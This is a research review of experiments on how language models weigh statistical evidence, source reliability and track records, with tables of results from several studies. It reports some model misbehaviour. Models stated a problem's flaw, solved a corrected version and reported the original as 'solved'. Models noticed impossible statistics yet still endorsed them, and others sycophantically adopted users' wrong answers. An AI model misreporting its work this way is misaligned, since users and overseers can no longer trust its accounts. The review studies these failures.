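Gemini stated a much lower probability when the evidence came from a weak source, but it gave the right answer about as often and was just as sure by the other two measures. It may have learned to give lower numbers for blog posts without relying on the posts any less. The prompt also encouraged lower numbers by asking for the probability that the answer was correct "based on the given evidence", which is close to asking Gemini to grade the evidence. The other two measures came from a prompt that asked only for an answer.

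However, a sensible person might do the same. Someone who knows nothing about soils and reads "volcanic ash" on a gardening blog will probably answer "volcanic ash" and add that they aren't sure. Because they have seen only one answer, better evidence for it would give them no reason to change it.

Kim and colleagues also tried evidence that reached the right answer by luck, such as a story in which someone at a trivia night guesses "haemoglobin" because it sounds scientific. On the science questions, GPT-4o was right 73.0% of the time with no evidence, 88.0% with a lucky guess and 91.5% with a proper explanation. Its stated confidence in the same three conditions was 92.5%, 90.2% and 98.6%. The guess raised accuracy almost as much as the explanation did, but slightly lowered stated confidence. Since every guess was correct, following it always gave the right answer. Pairing the same stories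 with wrong guesses would show how readily the model follows a guess it has described as doubtful.

### Why "only phrasing" also needs evidence

A model can therefore produce evidential phrasing fluently even if that phrasing doesn't determine what it treats as true. For example, models could recognise the warnings in training documents but mostly did not act on them. This makes it harder to establish that models represent only the wording. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, word counts predicted evidence grades better than the hidden states did, but that is a relationship between the claims and their labels, and it doesn't show that the models rely on those words.

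Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the claim that dance exercises prevent falls, whether the prompt says that a trial "suggests" it or "convincingly demonstrates" it, and whether the trial had 50 participants or 5,000. The model is using neither the strength of the evidence nor the wording. It might be relying on how plausible the claim sounds, or on how closely the text matches the question, which mattered most in the experiments with web pages. To show that a model relies only on phrasing, researchers must show that its answer changes with the phrasing but not with the evidence.

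## Statistical style and statistical validity

Statistics suit such a test because changing a few digits can make a result impossible while leaving the wording almost the same. In an experiment from June 2026, models gave much more weight to an estimate when it came with a sensible description of its method, and the description increased the weight nearly as much when the statistics beside it were meant to be impossible. The researchers conclude that models respond to the style of statistical writing and not to whether the numbers are valid. The evidence that models respond to style is fairly strong, but the evidence that they ignore validity is weaker, because only one of the three "impossible" statistics is clearly impossible, and the models partly discounted that one.

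### Four sources that disagree

In each test, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and then gave its own best estimate. In one chat, venture capital investors wanted to know what percentage of a company's customers stay with it. The sources were a partner and an analyst at the investment firm, a bank, and one of the company's customers. Two other chats had the same structure, one about the return on an advertising campaign and the other about the share of a county's population infected with a virus.

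The analyst presented the estimate in one of six ways:

| Presentation | What the analyst reports in the venture capital chat |
|---|---|
| Estimate only | A model of customer losses gives about 75% |
| Suitable method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, corrected for comparing several customer groups |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 72% to 78% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | The same, with a 95% interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and *p* = 0.0000001 |
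| Unsuitable method | An adjustment for uneven errors and a comparison with a "cohort baseline", 2,400 accounts |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, with *R*² = 0.89 |

The unsuitable methods are real procedures applied to the wrong task. For example, *R*² measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains, which has little to do with how precisely the analyst has estimated a single percentage.

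The researchers also varied which sources gave high or low estimates, which disclosed a conflict of interest, and whether the first speaker was senior. This made 2,304 versions of each chat. Six models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B) answered every version 20 times. The researchers randomized the analyst's name, so a reputation the models had learned for a particular name can't explain why one presentation worked better than another.

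The main measure, the Source Preference Index (SPI), places the model's estimate on a scale between the analyst and everyone else:

SPI = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's estimate − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other three sources. If their estimates are 45%, 48% and 45%, the consensus is 46%. If the analyst's estimate is 75%, a model that answers 46% has an SPI of 0, one that answers 75% has an SPI of 1, and one that answers 60.5% has an SPI of 0.5.

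When all three other sources disagreed with the analyst, adding a suitable method and valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average, with increases ranging from 0.236 in Qwen to 0.671 in OLMo. In the example, the average increase would move the model's answer by about 13 percentage points. Disclosed conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018, and seniority had no effect. The models responded much more strongly to presentation here than in the experiments with web pages, where added references and a neutral tone hardly helped. But an analyst who describes 18 months of data gives a better reason for the estimate than one who only states it, so a careful reader would also move toward the estimate.

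### An interval that is too narrow

The clearest test of validity is the venture capital interval. A 95% interval shows how far an estimate could plausibly be off because of chance in the sample. For a percentage, the usual margin on each side is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the proportion and *n* the number of cases. With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 2,400, this gives 1.96 × √(0.1875 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. The interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, or be somewhat wider if the analyst corrected for several comparisons. The reported margin is 0.03 points, nearly 58 times too small. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, the analyst would need about 58² times as many accounts, or some 8 million. One account out of 2,400 is already 0.04 points, so the interval is too narrow to allow for a single customer more or less.

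Across the three chats, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. That average hides a large difference between the chats, which shows up in a second measure, the analyst's share of all four sources' influence. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much the model's estimate changed when that source switched from a high to a low figure. Averaging their results for the six models gives:

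| Analyst's share of influence | Venture capital | Advertising | Public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the four sources | 19% | 22% | 33% |
| Estimate only | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Suitable method | 42% | 64% | 65% |
| Suitable method, valid statistics | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Unsuitable method, with or without statistics | 29–31% | 37–41% | 47–50% |

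The first row shows the score a model would get if it just averaged the four numbers. It differs from 25%, the researchers' benchmark for equal weighting, because the gap between the high and low figures is wider for some sources than for others.

In venture capital, the impossible interval added only about 30% as much to the analyst's share as the valid one did. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, it added nothing compared with giving no statistics. When the researchers instead asked which source was most credible, the impossible interval made Opus less likely to choose the analyst: it did so 94% of the time with no statistics, 98% with valid ones and 52% with the impossible interval. In the other two chats, the "impossible" statistics worked slightly better than the valid ones.

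### Whether the other statistics are impossible

In the advertising chat, the analyst compares sales in 14 regions. The probability of a result at least this extreme if the adverts had no effect, *p*, is 0.006 in the valid version and 0.00003 in the impossible one. The researchers argue that a permutation test compares the real result with the result under every possible choice of seven regions out of 14. There are 3,432 such choices, so the test can't produce a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

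But the analyst doesn't mention a permutation test or say that half the regions got the adverts, and other tests don't have this limit. Both versions report that the campaign earned 4.2 times what it cost, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.3. If that interval came from an ordinary *t*-test on the 14 regions, with 12 degrees of freedom, the *p*-value against breaking even would be about 0.00004. In that case, the "impossible" figure fits the interval well and the "valid" one doesn't.

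The two public health versions differ only in the correlation the analyst reports, which is 0.71 in the valid version and 0.97 in the other. The analyst estimates infections partly from virus in wastewater. The researchers consider 0.97 impossible because noise in the measurements should keep the correlation below about 0.75, and because, they say, the highest published values are around 0.87. The second reason is wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Correlation between SARS-CoV-2 RNA concentration in wastewater and COVID-19 cases in community*, reviewed 133 correlations ranging from −0.38 to 0.99. *Wastewater surveillance and an automated robot* reports 0.99 for a hospital, using ten-day averages, which smooth out much of the noise. These published correlations are with case counts, however, and the analyst's is cross-validated, which makes such a high value harder to reach. A reader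 should be suspicious of 0.97 but can't rule it out.

This changes what the average of 74% means. A lower *p*-value and a higher correlation are stronger evidence if they are real, so a model that accepts them should give the analyst more weight, as the models did. Only the venture capital chat shows how models respond to a number that can't be right. In that chat, most of the extra influence disappeared.

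### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The researchers tested whether the models could recognise the flaws by showing them only the analyst's claim and asking for any statistical issues. The models objected to every claim, including all the valid ones, so the researchers counted only replies that identified the specific flaw. The models often identified it. Opus 4.5, for example, worked out the correct interval for the venture capital claim and concluded that the reported one was roughly 50 times too narrow. In advertising, however, models rarely found the intended flaw even in this test. They may have been unable to find it, or may have had no good reason to assume a permutation test. Either way, their behaviour in the full advertising chat can't be a failure to use something they knew.

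In some cases, a model identified the problem in the full chat but still followed the analyst in the same reply. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and unrealistic, then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and answered 75%. OLMo flagged possible manipulation of the analysis by the analyst and also answered 75%.

Some of these replies are easier to defend than they look. A badly calculated interval doesn't make the 75% wrong, and the other sources gave no method. Someone might reasonably disregard the interval and still end up near 75%, though with more doubt about the analyst. Counting the suspect number in the analyst's favour is harder to defend. In one public health chat, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might be a sign of overfitting, then cited it as a reason for trusting the estimate.

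Newer models similarly sometimes repair a flaw and carry on. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems in which one changed value or assumption made the described situation impossible. In one problem, a gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when the other data imply that it lifts off its support. The prompt didn't warn that problems might be flawed, but models could end with "cannot solve". Three recent Claude models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as "solved".

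The same experiment also gives some reason to expect progress. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Sonnet 5 rejected three. But solving a problem is likely to expose the contradiction in it, whereas a model can average four colleagues' estimates without recalculating any of their intervals. Nobody has repeated the four-source experiment with these newer models.

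### Telling models to check

The researchers tried three additions to the instructions. The first was to evaluate all sources critically. The second was to check that each source's statistics were consistent and flag any that were not. The third was a checklist of the exact problems in the experiment: whether the precision fitted the sample size, whether a correlation exceeded what such data allow, and whether the method suited the study. The model was to give less weight to any source that failed these checks.

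Even the checklist lowered models' trust in both valid and impossible statistics. We would expect this if models object to every claim they are asked to review, because the instruction would then make them more critical without making them better at telling good numbers from bad. The weak test cases may also have contributed, since a model applying the checklist to the advertising claim would have no clear reason to pass one *p*-value and fail the other.

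Yang and Wang found a milder form of this trade-off when they retested four Claude models, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer valid ones. *BadScientist* (2025) tested AI reviewers on fabricated scientific papers. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still recommended acceptance, and explicitly asking them to check integrity sometimes raised the acceptance rate.

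### What the hidden states contain

For the internal analysis, the researchers used Qwen and OLMo, whose hidden states are open to inspection. They took the hidden states from layer 8 of 64, before the model began its written reasoning, and trained difference-in-means probes in one domain to test in another. With three domains, this gives six combinations of training and test domain. The average AUROCs were:

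| What the probe separates | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable from unsuitable methods | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid from impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The second probe performed close to chance, never exceeding 0.60 at any layer of either model. A small non-linear probe did no better, at 0.53 and 0.55. But the researchers could decode validity from the hidden states when the model was given only the claim. They infer that the model can represent whether statistics are valid but suppresses this information when combining several sources.

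They ruled out some simple explanations for the first probe's success. The suitable descriptions were longer, but the probe still had an AUROC of 0.79 after they removed length from OLMo's hidden states. Shared vocabulary didn't explain the result either, because descriptions in different domains had few words in common. The probe also wasn't just measuring the density of technical terms, because the unsuitable description had more of them in two domains and fewer in the third. A classifier based on density alone therefore usually transferred in the wrong direction, with an average AUROC of 0.33.

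But each domain had only one suitable and one unsuitable method, each in essentially a single wording. The six results also amount to only three comparisons, because whether a direction **w**₁ from one domain ranks a second domain's claims correctly on average depends on the sign of **w**₁ · **w**₂, and so does the result of the reverse test. If each comparison were a coin toss, all three would come out the right way one time in eight. The agreement between two models makes a coincidence less likely, but testing more methods per domain would provide much better evidence.

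The validity probe may have failed simply because the three flaws have little in common: an interval that is too narrow, a *p*-value that breaks an unstated limit, and a correlation that is surprisingly high. A model might detect each in a different way, or detect only the first. Within the venture capital chat, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly (0.995), even with four sources present. That probe may have learned only what "74.97–75.03%" looks like. Still, the information was there, so the model lacked at most a general signal of validity.

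### Following the analyst's message through the model

Causal tracing resembles activation patching but starts from a damaged prompt. The researchers added random noise to the tokens in which the analyst described the method and statistics. They then restored the original hidden states for one group of tokens at one layer and measured the share of the damage this undid. As with patching, this share, *ρ*, is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original answer. The researchers made the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and measured its answer as the average first digit of the estimate, weighted by each digit's probability.

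In Qwen, restoring the analyst's tokens had a large effect in the lower layers. Around layers 46 to 52, the effect moved to the last token, from which the model produces its estimate. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, which the researchers take as evidence that Qwen doesn't distinguish between them. But *ρ* is a proportion of each prompt's own effect, so the curves would also coincide if impossible statistics had half as much influence and took the same route through the layers. The first digit is also a crude measure, since an increase from 9% to 10% in the public health chat lowers it from 9 to 1.

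A second method, component attribution, is better suited to comparing amounts. A model's final hidden state is the sum of vectors from its components, which include attention heads and MLP layers. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. The researchers calculated how far each component's vector pushed the output towards the analyst's figure and away from the consensus. When the analyst stood alone, the push towards the analyst's figure was strong if the analyst's method was suitable and much weaker if it was not. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones made almost no difference. The MLP layers contributed four to eight times as much as the attention heads.

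This is good evidence that, at least in Qwen, something that distinguishes the two kinds of method description causally affects the output. The tracing counts only direct contributions to the output, so it could miss a component that works by changing later components. The choice of model also matters, because Qwen's estimates hardly changed in response to the impossible interval, even when it could reason first. Opus and Sonnet discounted the interval the most, but their hidden states are not public. The researchers repeated only part of the tracing on OLMo, in the venture capital chat, and OLMo had to answer in a format unlike its training.

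However, reasoning doesn't seem to cause or fix the problem. In the four models that can run with or without it, average SPI for valid and impossible statistics differed by at most 0.03 in both modes. The signal for method weakened during reasoning. By the end of the written reasoning, the probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.83 to 0.64 in Qwen and from 0.92 to 0.71 in OLMo.

### Why training might not teach models to check

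The researchers' untested explanation is that models learn to use appropriate technical vocabulary because it is a reliable sign of quality in published text, but get no practice at spotting invalid statistics because published statistics are almost always consistent with each other. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis about AI reviewers, which learn from a literature where more than 85% of results are positive and may therefore represent failure poorly.

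Inconsistent statistics are common, at least in psychology. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used software to recalculate 258,105 *p*-values from the other numbers reported with them. Of these, 9.7% were inconsistent, and 1.4% were wrong enough to change whether the result counted as significant. About half of the 16,695 articles with such tests had at least one inconsistency. The software slightly overcounts, and it checks for a different kind of error from an interval that is too narrow for its sample. Even so, the training data of a model trained on psychology papers would contain many numbers that don't fit together.

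The main obstacle may be that an inconsistent *p*-value usually doesn't affect the text that follows it, rather than that such errors are rare. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, a small model learned to detect falsehoods that occurred in only one example in a thousand, because a falsehood early in an example changed what came next. In a real paper, the authors haven't noticed the inconsistency, so they discuss the result as they would any other, and recalculating the *p*-value would do little to help a model predict the text. If this is right, adding more flawed papers to the training text would not help unless the text also revealed the flaws, as a correction or a critical review does.

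Later training doesn't teach models much about checking either. The researchers tested OLMo after each of four successive stages. They measured how much higher the SPI was for the sound version of a claim than for the flawed one:

| Stage | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 0.39 | 0.02 |
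| Reinforcement learning, first version | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, second version | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The reinforcement learning here rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These problems normally supply correct numbers, so the model learns to reason from them without questioning them. The researchers conclude that this training does not teach the model to verify numbers, although the last two differences in the right-hand column, while small, are distinguishable from zero. They did not test OLMo before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the results whether the preference for methodological style came from next-token training.

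### A grasp of method or a finer sense of style

Unsuitable methods mostly did not persuade the models, as they should have if the models were influenced by any technical language. In venture capital and advertising, an unsuitable method gave the analyst little more influence than the bare estimate. The models may represent, to some extent, which methods can answer which questions, which would be part of what an evidence grade requires.

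The suitable descriptions also give many concrete details about the data, such as the 18 months of customer records, the 14 regions and the eight wastewater plants, while the unsuitable ones mostly name abstract procedures. A model could prefer the first kind because it resembles the methods section of a good report, or because it has learned that "accounts" goes with "retention" and "instrumental variable" does not. The researchers describe their finding as a response to how analytical text is usually written.

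OLMo's choices fit the second explanation better. When asked to name the most credible source in public health, OLMo chose the analyst 2% of the time when the analyst gave only an estimate, and 77% of the time when the analyst gave an unsuitable method and statistics. In advertising, the share rose from 25% to 95%. Yet the probe separated suitable from unsuitable methods best in OLMo, and OLMo's numerical estimates reflected the difference. OLMo therefore doesn't consistently use whatever it represents about method.

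Varying statistical style and validity separately would help to show which one a model responds to. One version of the analyst's message could describe a suitable method in abstract terms, and another could describe an unsuitable one with dates, sample sizes and the names of the data sets. A better test would use the same description in two chats, but with a question it suits in only one of them. For example, a comparison of 14 regions with and without adverts can show what a campaign earned, but is of very little use for estimating how many people in a county are infected. If the description persuaded a model only where it suited the question, style alone could not be the reason.

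## How much source reliability changes a model's answers

A claim from a source that is usually right should change a reader's mind more than one from a source that is often wrong. Language models can often tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, but this affects their answers much less consistently. In the largest experiment with real news outlets, an outlet's reliability had almost no effect on how much its claim changed models' answers. When the prompt includes the sources' track records, the effect ranges from none to complete reliance on the source with the better record, even among models that identify the better source almost perfectly.

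### Real news outlets

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, they told the model that a named news outlet had given a figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the correct answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

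The 132 outlets fell into six equal groups, one for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity. The researchers measured reliability with a score that merges several sets of expert ratings. They varied outlets and figures independently, so the reliable outlets were right no more often than the others in this experiment, but nothing available to the models showed this.

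The main measure is called source discernment:

source discernment = rank correlation between |second answer − first answer| and the outlet's reliability

If a model first answers 40% and then 55%, its update is 15.

Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, updates had a correlation of 0.03 with reliability and 0.07 with popularity. No model scored above 0.06 for reliability, and larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. GPT-4o scored 0.03 higher than GPT-4o mini, but the newer GPT-5 scored 0.025 lower than GPT-4o. Larger and newer models were mostly better at moving further when a claim was closer to the truth than their own first answer. GPT-5 had the highest correlation on that measure, at 0.22.

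Source discernment understates the effect of reliability because it compares updates across questions with very different units. A model may change its answer by millions on one question and by two or three on another. Even if its updates were twice as large for reliable outlets, the units would largely determine how the updates ranked, and the correlation would be low. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared updates on the same question with the same multiplier. The more reliable outlet produced the larger update in 51% to 52% of these pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. Ties count as half, and models kept their first answer in about 48% of trials, so ties probably pulled this score towards 50%. If 60% of the pairs were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the more reliable outlet produced the larger update in 55% of the rest, which is still a weak preference.

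A model might also discount every outlet equally because it has only the user's word for what the outlet reported. The researchers tested this on two models, either telling them that they had searched the web and verified the outlet's claim or presenting the claim as a search result. Neither change made a significant difference, and the correlations stayed between 0.00 and 0.04.

A better defense of the models is that most of the reported figures were far from the truth. If a model is confident in the correct answer, 8, it should doubt a report that Reuters gave 24, and naming a different outlet should make little difference. Reliability should matter most when a model is unsure of its own answer, so a fairer test would analyze those questions separately.

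The slightly larger effect of popularity has at least two possible explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. The effect may also depend on whether a model has stored any information about an outlet. When Yang and Menczer asked for credibility ratings, larger models often declined to rate obscure sites, which is reasonable if they have no information about them.

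### Estimating reliability and applying the estimate

A model could fail to favour reliable outlets because it can't identify them, or because it can but doesn't use that information. To distinguish these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving their second answer. They also instructed the models to update more for more reliable sources.

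The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the expert scores, close to the 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found. The models' estimates were informative but often wrong. The models' updates correlated at only 0.089 with the expert scores but at 0.46 with their own ratings. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models fail at both steps, since 0.46 is also well below 1. But even a model that applied its ratings perfectly wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because the size of an update also depends on the units of the question.

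The 0.46 could also exaggerate how well models apply their ratings. The models rated each outlet after seeing its figure, so an implausible figure could have lowered both the rating and the update. The results give some evidence of this. If the models' ratings were the only link between updates and expert scores, the two would correlate at roughly 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice what the researchers found. Part of the difference may arise because they calculated the 0.41 across outlets rather than single trials. Collecting the ratings in a separate conversation, before the model sees any claim, would prevent the figures from influencing them.

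When Liao and Cao asked a model whether a page was a credible source, the outlet's reputation strongly affected the model's hidden states and its answer. The results with numerical questions suggest that reputation can have far less effect when the question is about the world.

### Invented sources and repeated claims

Preferences between types of source are much clearer in *Whose Facts Win?*, which used invented facts as well as invented sources. The prompt contains two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differ in one detail, such as the person's nationality, and the model must choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

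source preference = *P*(answer, sources named) − *P*(same answer, no sources named)

If naming a government agency as the source of one version of the information raises the probability a model gives it from 50% to 62%, the preference is 12 percentage points. All 13 open models preferred information with a source to information without one. Eleven ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers.

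These models knew neither the answer nor the reputation of any particular source, and the two versions were equally plausible, so the models had little besides the type of source to decide between them. By contrast, models in the experiment with real outlets already had an answer of their own, and every source was a news site. A preference too weak to change an existing answer could still shift the probability between two unfamiliar ones.

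The preference for official sources was easy to reverse. The researchers set a table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, which they presented in three ways:

- Two different users each supply a copy of the table. All the models now preferred the users' version, and the average source preference moved by 33.9 points.
- One user supplies the table twice. The models again preferred the repeated version, with a shift of 30.0 points.
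- Two different users appear together above a single copy of the table. The models kept their preference for the government, and the shift was only 6.2 points.

A second user who agrees adds at least some evidence, unlike a second copy from the same user. The models responded almost as much to the copy as to the two users with separate tables, and much less to two users who shared a table. So they responded mostly to repeated text, not to the number of users who provided it.

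Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard repetition weakened the effect, but usually didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and also told it to consider the sources' credibility. When government information competed with repeated information that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government, although the only sources in its training examples were newspapers and private individuals.

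The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models favored the same source as when they chose between tables, and favored it more strongly. In 38, they showed a significant preference for the other source. A model's answer about credibility is therefore a fairly good guide to which source it will follow, but not to how strongly it will favor that source.

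### Telling the model how accurate a source is

If the prompt states how often a source is right, the model doesn't need to recall anything about it. The earlier comparison of Gemma and Qwen in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* covered two of four models. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer for the wrong one that a source had chosen:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
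|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Claude also responded to the stated accuracy, though less than Gemma. GPT-5.4, like Qwen3-32B, hardly did. All four models followed an unnamed expert more often than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, which may be reasonable, since an expert could be right more than 90% of the time. But GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B responded to the word "expert" and hardly to the numbers, so their answers to the expert prompt are weak evidence that they represent reliability as a matter of degree.

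The table doesn't show how much the models should have moved. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, calculated this for questions with four options. Suppose that a predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If option X is right, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. By Bayes' rule, hearing "X" should therefore multiply the odds of X by

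3*r* / (1 − *r*)

A source with 25% accuracy is no better than guessing, so the model's odds on X should stay the same. At 95% accuracy, the odds should become 57 times higher, which would raise a probability of 20% to 93%. At 5% accuracy, the same probability should fall to about 4%.

The researchers tested small versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with about 2 billion parameters, and let them reason before answering. Raising the predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have raised the log-odds of its choice by 5.89. The actual increase was 1.46 in Qwen (25% of the correct amount) and 0.40 in Gemma (7%). Both models also moved towards the predictor's choice when its stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero, meaning the choice was certainly wrong.

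The models could move away from an option. When a professor ruled X out, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But almost any other mention of an answer seems to have made the models more likely to choose it. Attributing the answer to the user's dog raised its log-odds by at least 2 on average, and attributing it to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by about 0.44. The description of the source had an effect, but a general tendency to adopt suggestions partly hid it.

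Larger models may share that tendency to very different degrees. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers and a model changed its answer, it usually switched to the source's.

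Yet the difference between models could be much larger than the difference between sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also took two small open models and set to zero the 1,000 weights in each that contributed most to deference to the user. This made the models follow credible sources less too, even when those sources were right. At least in these models, some of the apparent response to reliability depends on a general willingness to change an answer.

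### Two sources with swapped track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu's *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of identification and influence. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which the model has to work out a fact, such as whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. In the main test, two observers disagree. The prompt includes eight earlier cases in which someone checked each observer's report. One observer was right in seven cases and the other in four.

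For identification, the researchers asked which observer had the better record. For influence, they asked in a separate conversation which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and repeated both questions. If observer 1 supports A and observer 2 supports B, the effect of the swap is

effect = share choosing B when observer 2 has the better record − share choosing B when observer 1 does

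An effect of 0 means that the swap made no difference overall, and 100 points means that the model always followed the better record.

The swap is a good control for wording because both versions of the prompt contain the same reports and the same two records, and differ only in which observer has which record. Word counts therefore can't distinguish the versions. The model also can't rely on stored reputations, because the observers are invented.

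The table gives results for the eight models that identified the better record at least 98% of the time. The results come from the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns are from a separate test, explained below. All effects are in percentage points.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of evidence quality |
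|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 7.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record almost as reliably but changed none of its answers after the swap. Failure to identify the better observer can't explain the low scores, because the effect was still only 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues kept just the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified that observer in both versions.

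These percentages overstate how well Qwen3.8-27B identified the observers' records, though. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, it recognised only 0.3% of the time that their records were equal, and it gave both exact scores correctly only 36% of the time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.3 recognised equal records at least 99% of the time, and both relied heavily on the records in their choices. A model may need more than a rough comparison before a record can affect its answer, but that doesn't explain why the records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's answers. Adding the exact scores to the prompt raised the effect of the swap to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at zero in Qwen3.8-27B.

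### Whether ignoring the record is a mistake

With only the two reports and two possible answers, the better record should decide which answer to favour. The first observer is right 7/8 of the time, and so is seven times as likely to support the right answer as the wrong one. The second is right half the time, which gives no information, so the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the first observer's answer. Eight cases are a small sample, but adding one success and one failure to each record, a common correction, lowers the first observer's accuracy only to 80% and leaves the second's at 50%, for odds of 4 to 1.

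However, the scenarios include a trusted record of the binder's location at 10:00, while the reports describe a later time and the question is about 14:00. Someone who thinks binders rarely move could follow the trusted record whenever the observers disagree, and would also score zero. In the swap test, part of the item's identifying label was also missing from the evidence, so the reports might not be about the right binder. Zhang and colleagues therefore define no correct answer for these choices.

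A model that ignores the records and responds to the order of the text is harder to defend. Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 43.7 points depending on whether the 10:00 record or the later reports came first in the prompt, even though the prompt gave the times of both. Order moved Qwen3.8-27B's choices by only 8.2 points. That model's choices moved by 44.2 points depending on when the reported events happened, so its zero for track records doesn't mean it ignored the reports altogether.

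### Quality and independence of the evidence

In a separate test, the two observers had equally good records and their reports agreed. The researchers varied the records (both 7/8 or both 4/8), whether the evidence showed the item's full label, and whether the reports came from two separate observations or one shared one. The last two columns of the table show the effects of a full label and of separate observations.

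The quality of the evidence had little effect on any of the 13 models. The largest effect was 15.1 points, in InternVL3.5-8B. But a partly hidden label is a fairly small defect, so this doesn't show that a serious one would also have little effect.

Some models responded far more than others to whether observations were independent, and these were not always the models that used track records. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to separate observations (70.2 points) but little to the observers' records (10.9 points), while GPT-6 Sol responded very little to separate observations (0.7 points) and strongly to records (94.3 points). GPT-6 Sol's weak response to independence makes some sense, because when only two answers are possible, observers who are right half the time provide no information even if they work separately, while a single observer with a record of 7/8 may be convincing enough alone.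 GPT-6 Sol almost never followed the reports in the first case and almost always did in the second, so independence could make little difference to its answers.

A further series of prompts added one feature at a time: a repeated message, then a second messenger passing on the same observation, then a second observation. The figures show how each step changed the share of choices, in percentage points:

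| Model | Same message repeated | Second messenger | Second observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
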